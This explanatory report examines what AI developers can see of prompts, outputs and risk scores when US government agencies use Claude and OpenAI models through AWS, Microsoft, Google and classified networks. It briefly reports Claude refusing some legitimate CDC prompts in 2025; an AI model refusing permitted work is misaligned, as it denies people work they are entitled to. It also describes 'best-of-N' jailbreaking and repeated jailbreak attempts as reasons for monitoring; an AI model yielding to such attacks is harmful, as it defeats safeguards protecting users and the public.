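# What AI developers can and cannot see when governments use their models through the cloud

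## Who handles a prompt when a government agency uses a cloud-hosted model?

A large language model is a program that takes a written instruction, called a prompt, and produces an output, which can be text, code or actions taken through other software. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models, and United States federal agencies use them for work ranging from routine paperwork to intelligence analysis. Many agencies reach a model through computers run by a company other than the developer. The developer may then see none of the prompts or outputs, although much of its ordinary safety practice relies on being able to see them.

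The usual arrangement has four parties. The developer trains the model. The host is the company or agency whose computers run the model and receive the prompts. The integrator is a contractor that builds the model into a product, and the customer is the agency whose staff use that product. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, announced an early arrangement of this kind, which let US intelligence and defence agencies use Anthropic's Claude models inside Palantir's AI Platform (AIP). The product ran in Palantir's own environment, which was accredited for Secret data, with support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. One company can fill two of these roles, as Palantir did here by acting as both the integrator and part of the host.

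### From the analyst to the model and back

When an analyst pastes a field report into such a product and asks for a summary, the text first passes through the agency's own systems, where administrators could read it and the agency could keep a copy. Whether a useful record exists depends on how the application is set up. For example, the AWS Security Blog tells customers who build on Amazon's model service that they must turn on logging for their application.

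The prompt next goes to the integrator's software, which usually adds standing instructions and often documents from the agency's databases, so the finished prompt can hold far more government data than the analyst's question did. The software has to handle all of this as readable text. Palantir's *AIP security and privacy* describes encryption, access controls and auditing at this step. According to the document, Palantir also signs data-protection agreements with its customers before it processes personal data for them, and it obtains guarantees from the companies that host the models. Under those guarantees, no employee of the host can read a prompt or output, and the host discards both as soon as it has answered. An arrangement without storage is usually called zero data retention.

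The host's servers then run the model on the prompt. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers, keeps each developer's models in a separate account that the developer cannot enter, and the traffic stays on Amazon's network, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS itself can store the text. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer can refuse all storage but then loses access to models that require it. These include the newest Claude models, for which AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have its staff review them. For those models on Bedrock, a promise as general as Palantir's can hold only if the customer has an exemption.

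The output returns along the same route, so anyone who could read the prompt can also read the output.

The developer is not part of that route. A trained model is a very large file of numbers with some software to run it, and a host that has a copy can answer prompts without contacting the developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department, treats it as undisputed that Anthropic's part in deployment on the department's systems is limited to providing the model. Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts. The commercial arrangement is similar. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, AWS and Google host and manage Claude on their own platforms, and Anthropic has no access to customers' prompts or outputs there, with an exception for its most capable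 models.

The company that sells an agency access to a model may not be the one that handles its prompts. Bedrock customers pay AWS, at rates that Anthropic sets. Agencies can also buy from Anthropic directly or through the reseller Carahsoft, which does not need to handle prompts. Anthropic's *Claude for government* explains that the product Anthropic sells to agencies as Claude for Government runs in Palantir's environment, so a contract with Anthropic does not mean that Anthropic runs the servers.

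The developer also relies on contracts to apply its usage policy, the rules on what its model may be used for. On defence work, it was Anthropic's platform partners that agreed to its policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy there, so it has to rely on a partner to pass the rules on to the agency and on somebody else to notice when a user breaks them.

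### Four kinds of visibility

It is too coarse to ask whether a developer can "see" government use, because four different things could be visible.

Prompts and outputs are the most revealing data a developer might see. A developer might instead see only risk scores, which are numbers that a classifier gives each prompt or output. A classifier is a smaller program that checks text for one kind of harm. A company can keep the scores after deleting the text. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as a breach of its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven.

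Usage statistics record how many requests a customer sends, how long they are, when they are sent and which model they go to. The host needs such data because it typically bills by the amount of text processed. It is less clear how much of this information reaches the developer. AWS's retention rules cover prompts and outputs but not billing counts. Since customers pay at the developer's rates, the developer presumably learns at least its total sales, but a total across all customers would reveal little about one agency.

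A developer can know who the customer is without seeing any content. For instance, when a customer asks to use one of the restricted models without storage, AWS decides account by account and model by model, in coordination with the developer. But if an agency works through an integrator, the account may be in the contractor's name and not identify the bureau using it.

Each kind of information supports different actions. A customer can be cut off without reading any text, as long as the customer's identity is known. Request counts are enough to detect a sudden tenfold rise in requests, but not to determine its cause. Judging whether a flagged request came from a weapons smuggler or from an analyst who studies weapons smuggling requires both reading the content and knowing who sent it.

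### How a developer polices a service it runs itself

A developer that runs a model on its own service is also the host, so all four kinds of visibility are available to it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers during a conversation, each built to detect a particular harm. If one detects an attempt to write malicious software, for example, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

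Other checks work on stored records. The company summarizes individual interactions and then examines each account's summaries together, which can expose an automated propaganda campaign whose individual messages look harmless. Investigators also compare an account's activity with typical patterns and with outside reports of attacks. After a detection, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, staff review the activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts involved. They use the findings to improve the classifiers and, when relevant, share them with governments and the public.

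Storage matters because some misuse cannot be detected from any single prompt. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives this as the reason for keeping data from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that sophisticated attackers spread a job over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss them. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic does not publish a figure for how much misuse it would miss without the stored data. Many of its customers in regulated industries also told it that they found such storage difficult to accept.

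Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. The total can include bans for breaching the terms of service or the rules on supported countries, as well as for harmful use. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. Automated flags are sometimes wrong, and correcting them takes a person with access to the facts.

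When another company hosts the model, the host does much of this work. The European edition of AWS's guidance, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's own terms and of the developers' terms. If a check finds a possible breach, AWS may email the address on the account to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or doesn't answer.

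Checks for child sexual abuse material show how responsibility passes from the developer to the cloud provider. Anthropic checks for this material on the services it runs itself, and in the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. On Bedrock, AWS runs the checks and may file the report. AWS's description of the process includes no step at which the developer learns of the case.

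### Commercial cloud, government regions and classified networks

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) limits where federal agencies can put their data by setting security requirements for the cloud services they use. In 2026, it replaced the term "authorization" with "certification" and the levels Low, Moderate and High with Classes B, C and D, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. FedRAMP (2026) describes the new Class A as an entry tier. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. Vendors still use the old names, such as "FedRAMP High" for Class D.

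The Defense Department adds its own scale of Impact Levels, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains. The table follows DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the security guide for companies that host the department's data.

| Impact Level | What it may hold | Who shares the environment | How users connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Government, companies and the public | The internet |
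| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Mainly government bodies and their contractors | Approved military gateways; other customers arrange their own private or internet connections |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and their contractors | As for Level 4 |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors on Secret networks | Private links to the department's Secret network or other approved circuits |

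Level 2 is close to ordinary commercial cloud. Levels 4 and 5 typically mean separate government regions, such as AWS GovCloud. For Bedrock in those regions, AWS lets some descriptive data about customised models and reserved capacity leave only when the customer asks it to investigate a fault. AWS does not list prompts or outputs among the data that can leave.

At Level 6, the host must run the service on entirely dedicated infrastructure, separate from its other systems, though DISA expects the service to closely match the commercial product. Classified networks of this sort are air-gapped, with no connection to the public internet. For data above Secret, DISA refers agencies to the intelligence community's cloud services. Anthropic lists Claude as available through Bedrock in AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions.

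This scale ranks how well an environment keeps outsiders away from data, so it doesn't show how much a developer can see, which may be nothing even at the commercial end. Security certification also tends to push agencies away from services that developers run themselves. In late 2026, neither Anthropic's own programming interface nor Claude Enterprise, its product for large organisations, had FedRAMP certification. Anthropic directed agencies that needed it to AWS, Google or the product inside Palantir's environment. The company has applied for Moderate certification for Claude Enterprise, so this may change for less sensitive work.

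The security rules also leave out the developer. DISA holds the prime contractor responsible for compliance and requires it to write the security requirements into every subcontract, down to the company that owns the data centre. Anthropic points out that FedRAMP and the Impact Levels certify cloud services, and that a model is a software component inside one. A developer that only supplied the model holds no government data to protect, so nobody in the chain of subcontracts has an evident reason to keep it informed.

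### Why agencies hold the data back

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the most general legal limit on what an agency can share with a developer. It bars an agency from disclosing records about a person from its filing systems without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. Agencies use the exceptions to let contractors process records for them. Enforcing a developer's own usage policy is a different purpose, so the agency would probably need a separate legal basis to give the developer the text of prompts. Tax and criminal-justice records are subject to even stricter rules.

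Controlled unclassified information is a wider category. DISA defines it as information the government creates or possesses that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect by controlling its handling or circulation. It is not classified, but agencies may not share it freely.

The rules for classified material are stricter. To read it, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This clearance allows the company to support classified projects, but it does not give any employee a need to know what an analyst asked. The number or timing of requests from a military unit can also be classified, since it might reveal an operation.

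### The duties at stake

Contracts or laws may still require a developer to detect misuse, report incidents to an authority, or deliver safety updates. Detecting misuse means finding and stopping use that breaks the developer's policy or endangers people. An incident is a case in which the developer's model caused serious harm or came close to it. A safety update changes a model, its classifiers or its settings to correct a known danger.

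The separation affects detection, incident reporting and safety updates differently. It hinders detection most directly, because detection depends on content, or at least on scores and some idea of who is asking. A developer that sees no prompts could still report an incident if the agency, the integrator or the host told it what had happened. Once the developer knows of a fault, it can prepare a safety update without seeing government data, but it cannot install the update on somebody else's servers. It may also never learn of a fault that appears only in government use.

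## What can the developer see when the agency uses a commercial cloud?

On Amazon Bedrock and on Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, the developer currently receives no prompts or outputs. The cloud provider may keep some of them, and its staff may read some of what it keeps. The rules vary with the model, the account and the region, and Amazon changed its rules twice in 2026. Microsoft also sells Claude under a different arrangement, in which Anthropic runs the service and receives the prompts.

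### Microsoft's checks on OpenAI models

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft says it runs the models on Azure, its own cloud, with no link to ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming interface, and does not give OpenAI access to prompts or outputs. Microsoft is therefore responsible for abuse monitoring, which means checking whether customers' use breaks the provider's rules.

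Microsoft says the checking starts with classifiers that examine prompts and outputs for harmful content and rate its severity. Other software then looks for patterns across a customer's requests, such as how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. A customer who repeatedly tries to talk the model out of its safety rules (jailbreaking) is more likely to get a high score than one who sets off a classifier once.

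If the text or the pattern looks suspicious, Microsoft may take a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. Another language model normally reviews the sample, and the monitoring system does not store the text that model processes. If the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable, a Microsoft employee may read the sample instead.

Human review does require storage. Microsoft stores the text in the part of the world where the customer set up the service, and it keeps each customer's data separate. Its reviewers can open only text that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern. They work from secured computers, and a manager must approve their access. Microsoft does not say in its description of the process how long it keeps the text.

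Once a review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension without that chance. OpenAI has no part in the process as Microsoft describes it.

### Modified abuse monitoring

Customers that handle very sensitive data, or have no right to let Microsoft store and read it, can apply for modified abuse monitoring, an approved exemption from storage and human review. According to Microsoft, only customers and partners with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, and they must meet further requirements. The criteria may be stricter for some advanced models. A large federal department would probably have an account team, but a small agency that buys through a reseller might not.

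The exemption stops Microsoft from storing text for abuse monitoring and its staff from reading it. Automated systems may still review requests as they pass through the service. If they find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account and may ask the customer to accept human review again to avoid further restrictions.

An agency can check that the exemption is working by looking in the account's technical settings. If the account is exempt, the property "ContentLogging" appears with the value "false". If storage is still on, the property does not appear, so an administrator who doesn't find it should assume that logging is active.

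Microsoft warns that without human review, detection of abuse "may be less accurate". It kept the warning in its April 2026 guidance but did not estimate how much accuracy might fall. Lower accuracy could mean more missed abuse, more false alarms or both. Errors are most likely in ambiguous cases, because the automated reviewer would otherwise have passed those to a person.

### Claude on Microsoft's cloud

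An agency that buys Claude through Foundry gets different terms, even though the requests also run on Azure. According to Microsoft, Anthropic operates the service and is the data processor, the company responsible for handling the customer's data. Anthropic, the developer, is therefore effectively the host. A customer can ask for zero data retention, but Anthropic's systems still have to receive the prompt to answer it.

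Anthropic's 30-day storage rule normally makes zero retention unavailable for Claude Fable 5 and its successors, the most capable Claude models on general sale. A Foundry customer with zero retention must create a separate Azure subscription to use Fable, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. "Covered Models" is Anthropic's term for models it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards.

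An agency therefore can't tell from the cloud company's name alone what the developer can see. The same is true of Amazon, which sells Claude both through Bedrock and through a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS. In the second product, Anthropic handles the retained data under the same controls as on its own service.

### Amazon's general rule and its exceptions

Amazon describes Bedrock's security design as "zero operator access", meaning that its own staff should not be able to access customers' prompts and outputs. It makes exceptions for particular models and for suspected child sexual abuse material. Zero data retention is a separate promise not to store prompts and outputs. A host could offer zero operator access without zero data retention by storing text in a form that its staff cannot open.

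Customers control storage through a setting with several levels, which AWS arranges from the strictest to the most permissive:

- `none` forbids AWS to store prompts or outputs or to share them with the developer.
- `default` applies the model's own storage rule, which may let AWS keep text to prevent abuse.
- `aws_review` also allows AWS staff to read stored text when the developer requires human review.
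- `provider_data_share` once gave permission to share text with the developer. AWS now calls it a legacy setting and says that choosing it does not cause any sharing.

The setting is a limit on what the customer will accept. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, does not require storage, so AWS keeps none of its prompts even if the account allows human review. Fable requires storage, so any request to it from an account set to `none` fails. An organisation can also lock the setting centrally so that no single office can loosen it to try a new model.

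For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag. It stores that traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis, and eligible customers can ask their account team for zero retention. The exceptions are four models from the gpt-oss family, which OpenAI has released for anyone to download. AWS wrote the retention rule for OpenAI's models as a group, so it also covers the latest ones on Bedrock unless AWS exempts them separately.

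The rule for Fable is much broader, because the 30-day storage covers all traffic, whether or not a classifier flags it. AWS's abuse-detection rules allow human review only of flagged traffic, but its retention rules allow AWS to review the content of any request. An agency with strict rules on who may see its data should ask AWS which rule applies.

### Sharing with Anthropic in June 2026

The current rules replaced stricter ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and only a small group of vetted customers could use Mythos. On Bedrock, both models accepted only one setting, `provider_data_share`. Customers who chose it told AWS to keep their prompts and outputs and share them with Anthropic. Anthropic required 30 days of storage and human review.

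AWS told customers in its launch post that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". This reversed AWS's usual promise to keep Bedrock customers' prompts from the developer.

Anthropic gave its usual reason for storage, that some misuse is visible only across many requests. One example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Anthropic later added that attackers had stolen some business customers' login credentials, a kind of misuse that is hard to spot without knowing what normal traffic looks like.

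By default, no Anthropic staff could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. The company deleted the conversations after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required keeping them.

It was unclear where the text went. In a shorter notice of the same launch, AWS (2026) presented Bedrock as the option that keeps data within AWS. Anthropic also told Bedrock customers that retained data stayed in AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher writing for Securosis, suggested that both accounts could be true if the data stayed on Amazon's computers and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. In that case, storing the data in AWS would do little to keep an agency's prompts from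 the developer.

### How customers reacted

Farris argued that many regulated organisations had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the developer. Under the new terms, Anthropic became another company with access to their data, so they would have to amend contracts and review the legal basis for each use. He also worried that the US government could obtain the text from Anthropic, a concern that matters more to European companies than to federal agencies.

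Farris's criticism of the launch also applies to agencies. AWS introduced the sharing setting at the same time as the models, without warning security teams. Anyone with a suitable access key could change it for a whole account with one command. AWS logged some of these changes separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing alarms could miss them. AWS provided a way to block the setting across an organisation, but Farris found that the instructions were not yet public when the models went on sale.

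Other customers had legal objections. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quoted a German practitioner who called the terms a deal-breaker. A customer with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US law requires before a supplier can handle such records. Both comments were on Reddit, so they don't show how common such objections were. Microsoft also limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

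The first period of sharing was short because on 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models for all users, citing a US government export-control directive. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Bedrock the next day, as Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed.

By September, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies were restricting their use of advanced models over privacy concerns, according to *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, a Tom's Hardware article that drew on reporting by The Information. Palantir's restrictions are particularly relevant to the agencies that use Claude through its products.

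### Zero retention returns for some customers

OpenAI took a different approach on 19 August, when it announced Private Safety Processing, a system intended to find patterns across many requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

In the zero-retention version, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated systems examine it there and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer gets the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that it can review them.

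These terms apply to OpenAI's own service, where OpenAI otherwise keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Approved customers can exclude their content from the logs, but they then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can withdraw this exemption for a particular model and customer after written notice. It can then store the customer's text in encrypted form without human review, or keep flagged text for its staff to read when it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

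Anthropic changed its position about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, when it released Fable 5.1. It introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for misuse over a rolling period and send alerts directly to the customer, so no one at Anthropic has to read the text. Anthropic does not say whether it also receives a copy of the alert, or at least its category, which OpenAI says it gets.

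Thirty days of storage is still the default for Mythos and Fable 5.1, so the headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) overstates the change. The article described the change as a reversal after pressure from businesses. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new programme is ready for them. Anthropic can change or withdraw this arrangement, and its usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply. It consulted public-sector customers on the design but has not said which federal agencies would qualify.

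AWS changed its terms at the same time. It introduced the `aws_review` setting with Fable 5.1, according to IT Brief Australia, and stopped treating the older sharing setting as an instruction to send text to Anthropic. Under the current terms, AWS does the review instead of Anthropic for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

AWS's temporary zero-retention exemption for Bedrock customers in the new programme is due to end on 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to store all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days, though the programme is meant to let customers supply their own storage and encryption keys. If those features are late, an agency that relies on the exemption could have to choose between letting AWS store its traffic and giving up the model.

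### Where Amazon's privacy promises disagree

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* makes a general promise to customers that inputs and outputs are "never shared with model providers". The June terms for Fable and Mythos contradicted that promise. AWS's retention rules at the time described `provider_data_share` as an instruction to retain data and share it with developers.

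The general promise now matches the specific rules on sharing, but it does not mention that AWS stores all Fable traffic or that AWS staff may read some of it. An official who relied on the promise could learn that Anthropic would not see the prompts and wrongly assume that nobody else would either.

AWS says that Bedrock does not share content with developers "today", which leaves open whether any text reached Anthropic during the summer. Accounts that chose the old sharing setting can keep it, but AWS recommends switching to `aws_review` because that name describes what now happens. Agencies also have another reason to switch, because the old setting leaves in place a permission that AWS could use again if its policy changed.

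All these promises concern content. AWS does not say in its retention rules whether Anthropic or OpenAI receives risk scores or counts of flagged requests. On their own services, both developers collect metadata about business customers' use, according to Tom's Hardware, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises this information. They may not receive the same data from Bedrock.

### Google Cloud

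Google hosts both Claude and its own Gemini models on its Agent Platform. When an agency uses Gemini there, the developer and the host are the same company, so Google's internal rules would have to limit its model developers' access to the agency's prompts, as the separation between companies does on Bedrock.

The clearest evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, which says that a Google Cloud customer must turn on 30-day retention to use Fable and that the retained text stays in Google's environment. Anthropic does not specify whether its own staff or Google's would review flagged text there. As Farris pointed out about AWS, a developer may still have access to text that stays on a host's computers. Anthropic plans to offer its customer-controlled storage on Google Cloud too, and until then some eligible customers can have zero retention.

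Anthropic's terms do not cover Google's own abuse checks or how Google handles Gemini prompts, so the table at the end of this section marks those cells as unknown.

### Do government regions offer the same models?

Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for US government customers, has less abuse monitoring than the commercial service. Microsoft classifies and filters content there by default but does not run all of its other checks. It says customers are responsible for taking reasonable measures to detect and limit misuse. It has also said that no Azure OpenAI feature available there stored customer data. If so, Azure Government would lack the data store that Microsoft's human reviewers use on the commercial service.

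According to Microsoft, the limit on monitoring was still in place in April 2026. Agencies appear to get much of what commercial customers get from modified abuse monitoring, without having to apply separately. They also take on the monitoring that Microsoft no longer does, so if an agency doesn't set up its own checks, there may be nobody looking for patterns across its users' requests.

Since Microsoft wrote those terms, it has added GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna to Azure Government, along with a service for building agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks over several steps. On the commercial cloud, some agent features store the conversation so that the work can continue. The older statement that nothing stores data may therefore no longer hold for every feature in Azure Government. OpenAI's own service now offers GPT-6 models, but it is uncertain whether Azure Government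 does.

Bedrock is available in both AWS GovCloud regions. AWS publishes its model list and security approvals separately, so a region with Bedrock may not have every model. When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS offered it only in two standard commercial regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. It is unconfirmed whether GovCloud now has Fable or OpenAI's closed models, and whether the exceptions for stored traffic would apply to them there.

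### Calling a commercial model from GovCloud

An agency with an application in GovCloud can use a model that isn't available there yet by connecting the application to Bedrock in a standard region. AWS has published instructions for doing this. The agency has to build the connection because GovCloud and the standard regions belong to different partitions, which are sections of Amazon's cloud with no built-in connection between them.

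The application sends its request to a small program inside GovCloud. This program fetches an access key for the agency's account in the standard region, encrypts the request and sends it to Bedrock there. Bedrock runs the model and returns the output by the same route. The connection can use the public internet, an encrypted tunnel called a virtual private network, or a dedicated private line.

A private line reduces the risk of interception, but it does not change who receives the prompt. With each option, the prompt and any attached documents leave GovCloud, and Bedrock processes them in the commercial partition, as AWS warns. The agency also gives up GovCloud's protection of having only US citizens as administrators. AWS suggests the method mainly for experiments and early development, though an agency can use it for finished applications if its compliance rules allow.

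The storage rules of the standard region then apply. If the agency uses Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no text. If it uses Fable, AWS stores the prompt and output outside GovCloud for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review them. A stricter setting in GovCloud does not prevent this, because the setting applies only to the region where the customer makes it.

Bedrock can also spread requests across several regions to find spare capacity. If an agency turns this on, AWS stores any retained text in the region that handled the request. The sample code that AWS published for Fable 5 used a global version of this feature. If an agency copied that code unchanged, AWS could process and store some of its prompts abroad.

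Under the current terms, the developer still sees none of this text. In June, however, the same connection would have let AWS share a GovCloud application's prompts with Anthropic if the agency had accepted sharing in its commercial account. The people who ran the GovCloud application might not have known about that choice.

The connection also splits the records of who did what. The application's logs stay in GovCloud, while the standard region can keep an audit trail of the calls to Bedrock. Because the small program makes every call with the agency's shared key, that trail would probably identify the program rather than the employee who wrote the prompt. An investigator would need both sets of records to trace a suspicious request to a person.

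Microsoft suggested a similar connection in 2023, before Azure Government had its own OpenAI models. It recommended that agencies first get approval to turn off data logging, and said that no copy of their prompts would then remain in the commercial cloud. Amazon's instructions do not include an equivalent step, so an agency that follows them should check the storage rule for its chosen model before sending any real data.

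### Visibility by service and setting, December 2026

The table is current as of 5 December 2026 unless a row gives another date. "Text" means prompts and outputs. The table leaves out the special rules for child sexual abuse material.

| Service and setting | Text kept for safety checks | Staff who may read it | Does the developer receive text? | Does the developer receive risk scores or alerts? |
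|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, models that allow zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | None | None | No | Unknown |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All, up to 30 days | AWS | No | Unknown |
| Bedrock, Fable with temporary zero retention, to 31 December 2026 | None | None | No | Unknown |
| Bedrock, OpenAI models other than the exempt gpt-oss models | Flagged text, up to 30 days | Unknown; AWS describes automated analysis | No | Unknown |
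| Bedrock, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the June 2026 terms | All, 30 days | Anthropic | The terms allowed it; actual sharing unknown | Unknown |
| Bedrock in GovCloud, Fable and OpenAI's closed models | Unknown; availability unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GovCloud application calling Bedrock in a standard region | Depends on the model, as in the rows above | AWS, if the model requires review | No | Unknown |
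| Azure OpenAI, standard monitoring | Text selected for human review; period unknown | Microsoft | No | Unknown |
| Azure OpenAI, modified abuse monitoring | None | None | No | Unknown |
| Azure Government, OpenAI models (terms as of April 2026) | None under the published terms; unknown for newer agent features | Unknown for newer agent features | Unknown for newer agent features | Unknown |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, zero retention | None | None | Yes, while answering the request | Unknown |
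| Claude Fable in Microsoft Foundry, default terms | All, 30 days | Anthropic, mainly for flagged text | Yes | Yes, from Anthropic's own checks |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable | All, 30 days | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google Cloud, Gemini models | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, Google is also the host | Unknown |
| OpenAI's own service, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | All monitored text, in storage the customer controls; period unknown | The customer's staff | Yes, while answering the request; OpenAI's staff cannot read it | Yes, category and severity |

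## What can the developer see once the model runs on a classified network?

Anthropic sees almost nothing of how the Defense Department uses Claude. It cannot read the department's prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring program assigns to them. OpenAI, by contrast, says that its own classifiers and security-cleared staff check how the department uses its models, but the contract clauses it has published do not mention those checks.

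The best public evidence comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic filed in March 2026, after the department (which the government now calls the Department of War) declared the company a supply chain risk. The two sides disagreed over whether Anthropic could interfere with military operations, so they had to describe how Claude runs on systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic won the first case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it, two to one, in the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September.

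### What Anthropic can see of Claude Gov

The department has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers, since March 2025. Customers use the models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that these models have only a limited form of the live safeguards that Anthropic runs on commercial Claude.

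A monitoring program records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot block a request or change the model's behavior. Anthropic has no access to the scores, and Judge Lin did not say who holds them or whether anybody reviews them. If nobody reviews them, the program only leaves a record for a later investigator.

The usage policy limits the department's work only by contract, and by January 2026 it was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and strike it on its own. If a military unit had broken either rule, Anthropic would not have learned of it from its own systems.

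Anthropic also sees little of the testing before a model goes into use. The department and the cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to any feedback and requests the department sends.

People can still tell Anthropic how the model performs. Government customers, for example, gave it positive feedback on Claude. In 2025 Anthropic also learned that Claude was refusing some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial model, and it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The court's account doesn't include how Anthropic found out.

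Judge Lin made no separate finding about request counts or billing data, so it is unclear whether Anthropic receives any for Claude Gov.

### How strong is this evidence?

Nearly all the findings on visibility rest on one sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. It is the source for the findings that the risk scores are inaccessible, that the policy is purely contractual, that Anthropic cannot view prompts and that it plays a small part in testing. A second declaration, from the company's chief science officer, covers how Anthropic trains Claude. Judge Lin decided the case on written evidence without a trial, so no court has examined the systems themselves.

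Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it had no access, but the department offered no evidence against Ramasamy's account. The department had an equally strong interest in showing that Anthropic did have access, and it was in a better position to check because it controls the networks and was auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious or accidental intrusions. As Judge Lin noted, the department relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own arguments. It eventually told the court that real-time access to a deployed model was not its "true concern".

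That makes the lack of access about as well established as it could be without an independent technical inspection. The finding on risk scores is a little weaker, because the outcome of the case did not depend on it and the department had less reason to challenge it.

The findings apply to Claude on the department's systems, as the parties described them up to August 2026. Another developer could negotiate a different arrangement on the same kind of network.

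### The "any lawful use" policy

The dispute began over what the department could do with Claude. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

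On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand a general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract the department uses to buy AI services.

The "any lawful use" clause limits which uses a developer can object to if it learns of them, but does not determine who can read prompts. Under Anthropic's policy, the department could breach its agreement by doing something legal, such as a form of bulk surveillance that Congress had never thought to prohibit. Under an "any lawful use" clause, only illegal use is a breach, so the developer has less reason to monitor the department's work and weaker grounds for asking about it.

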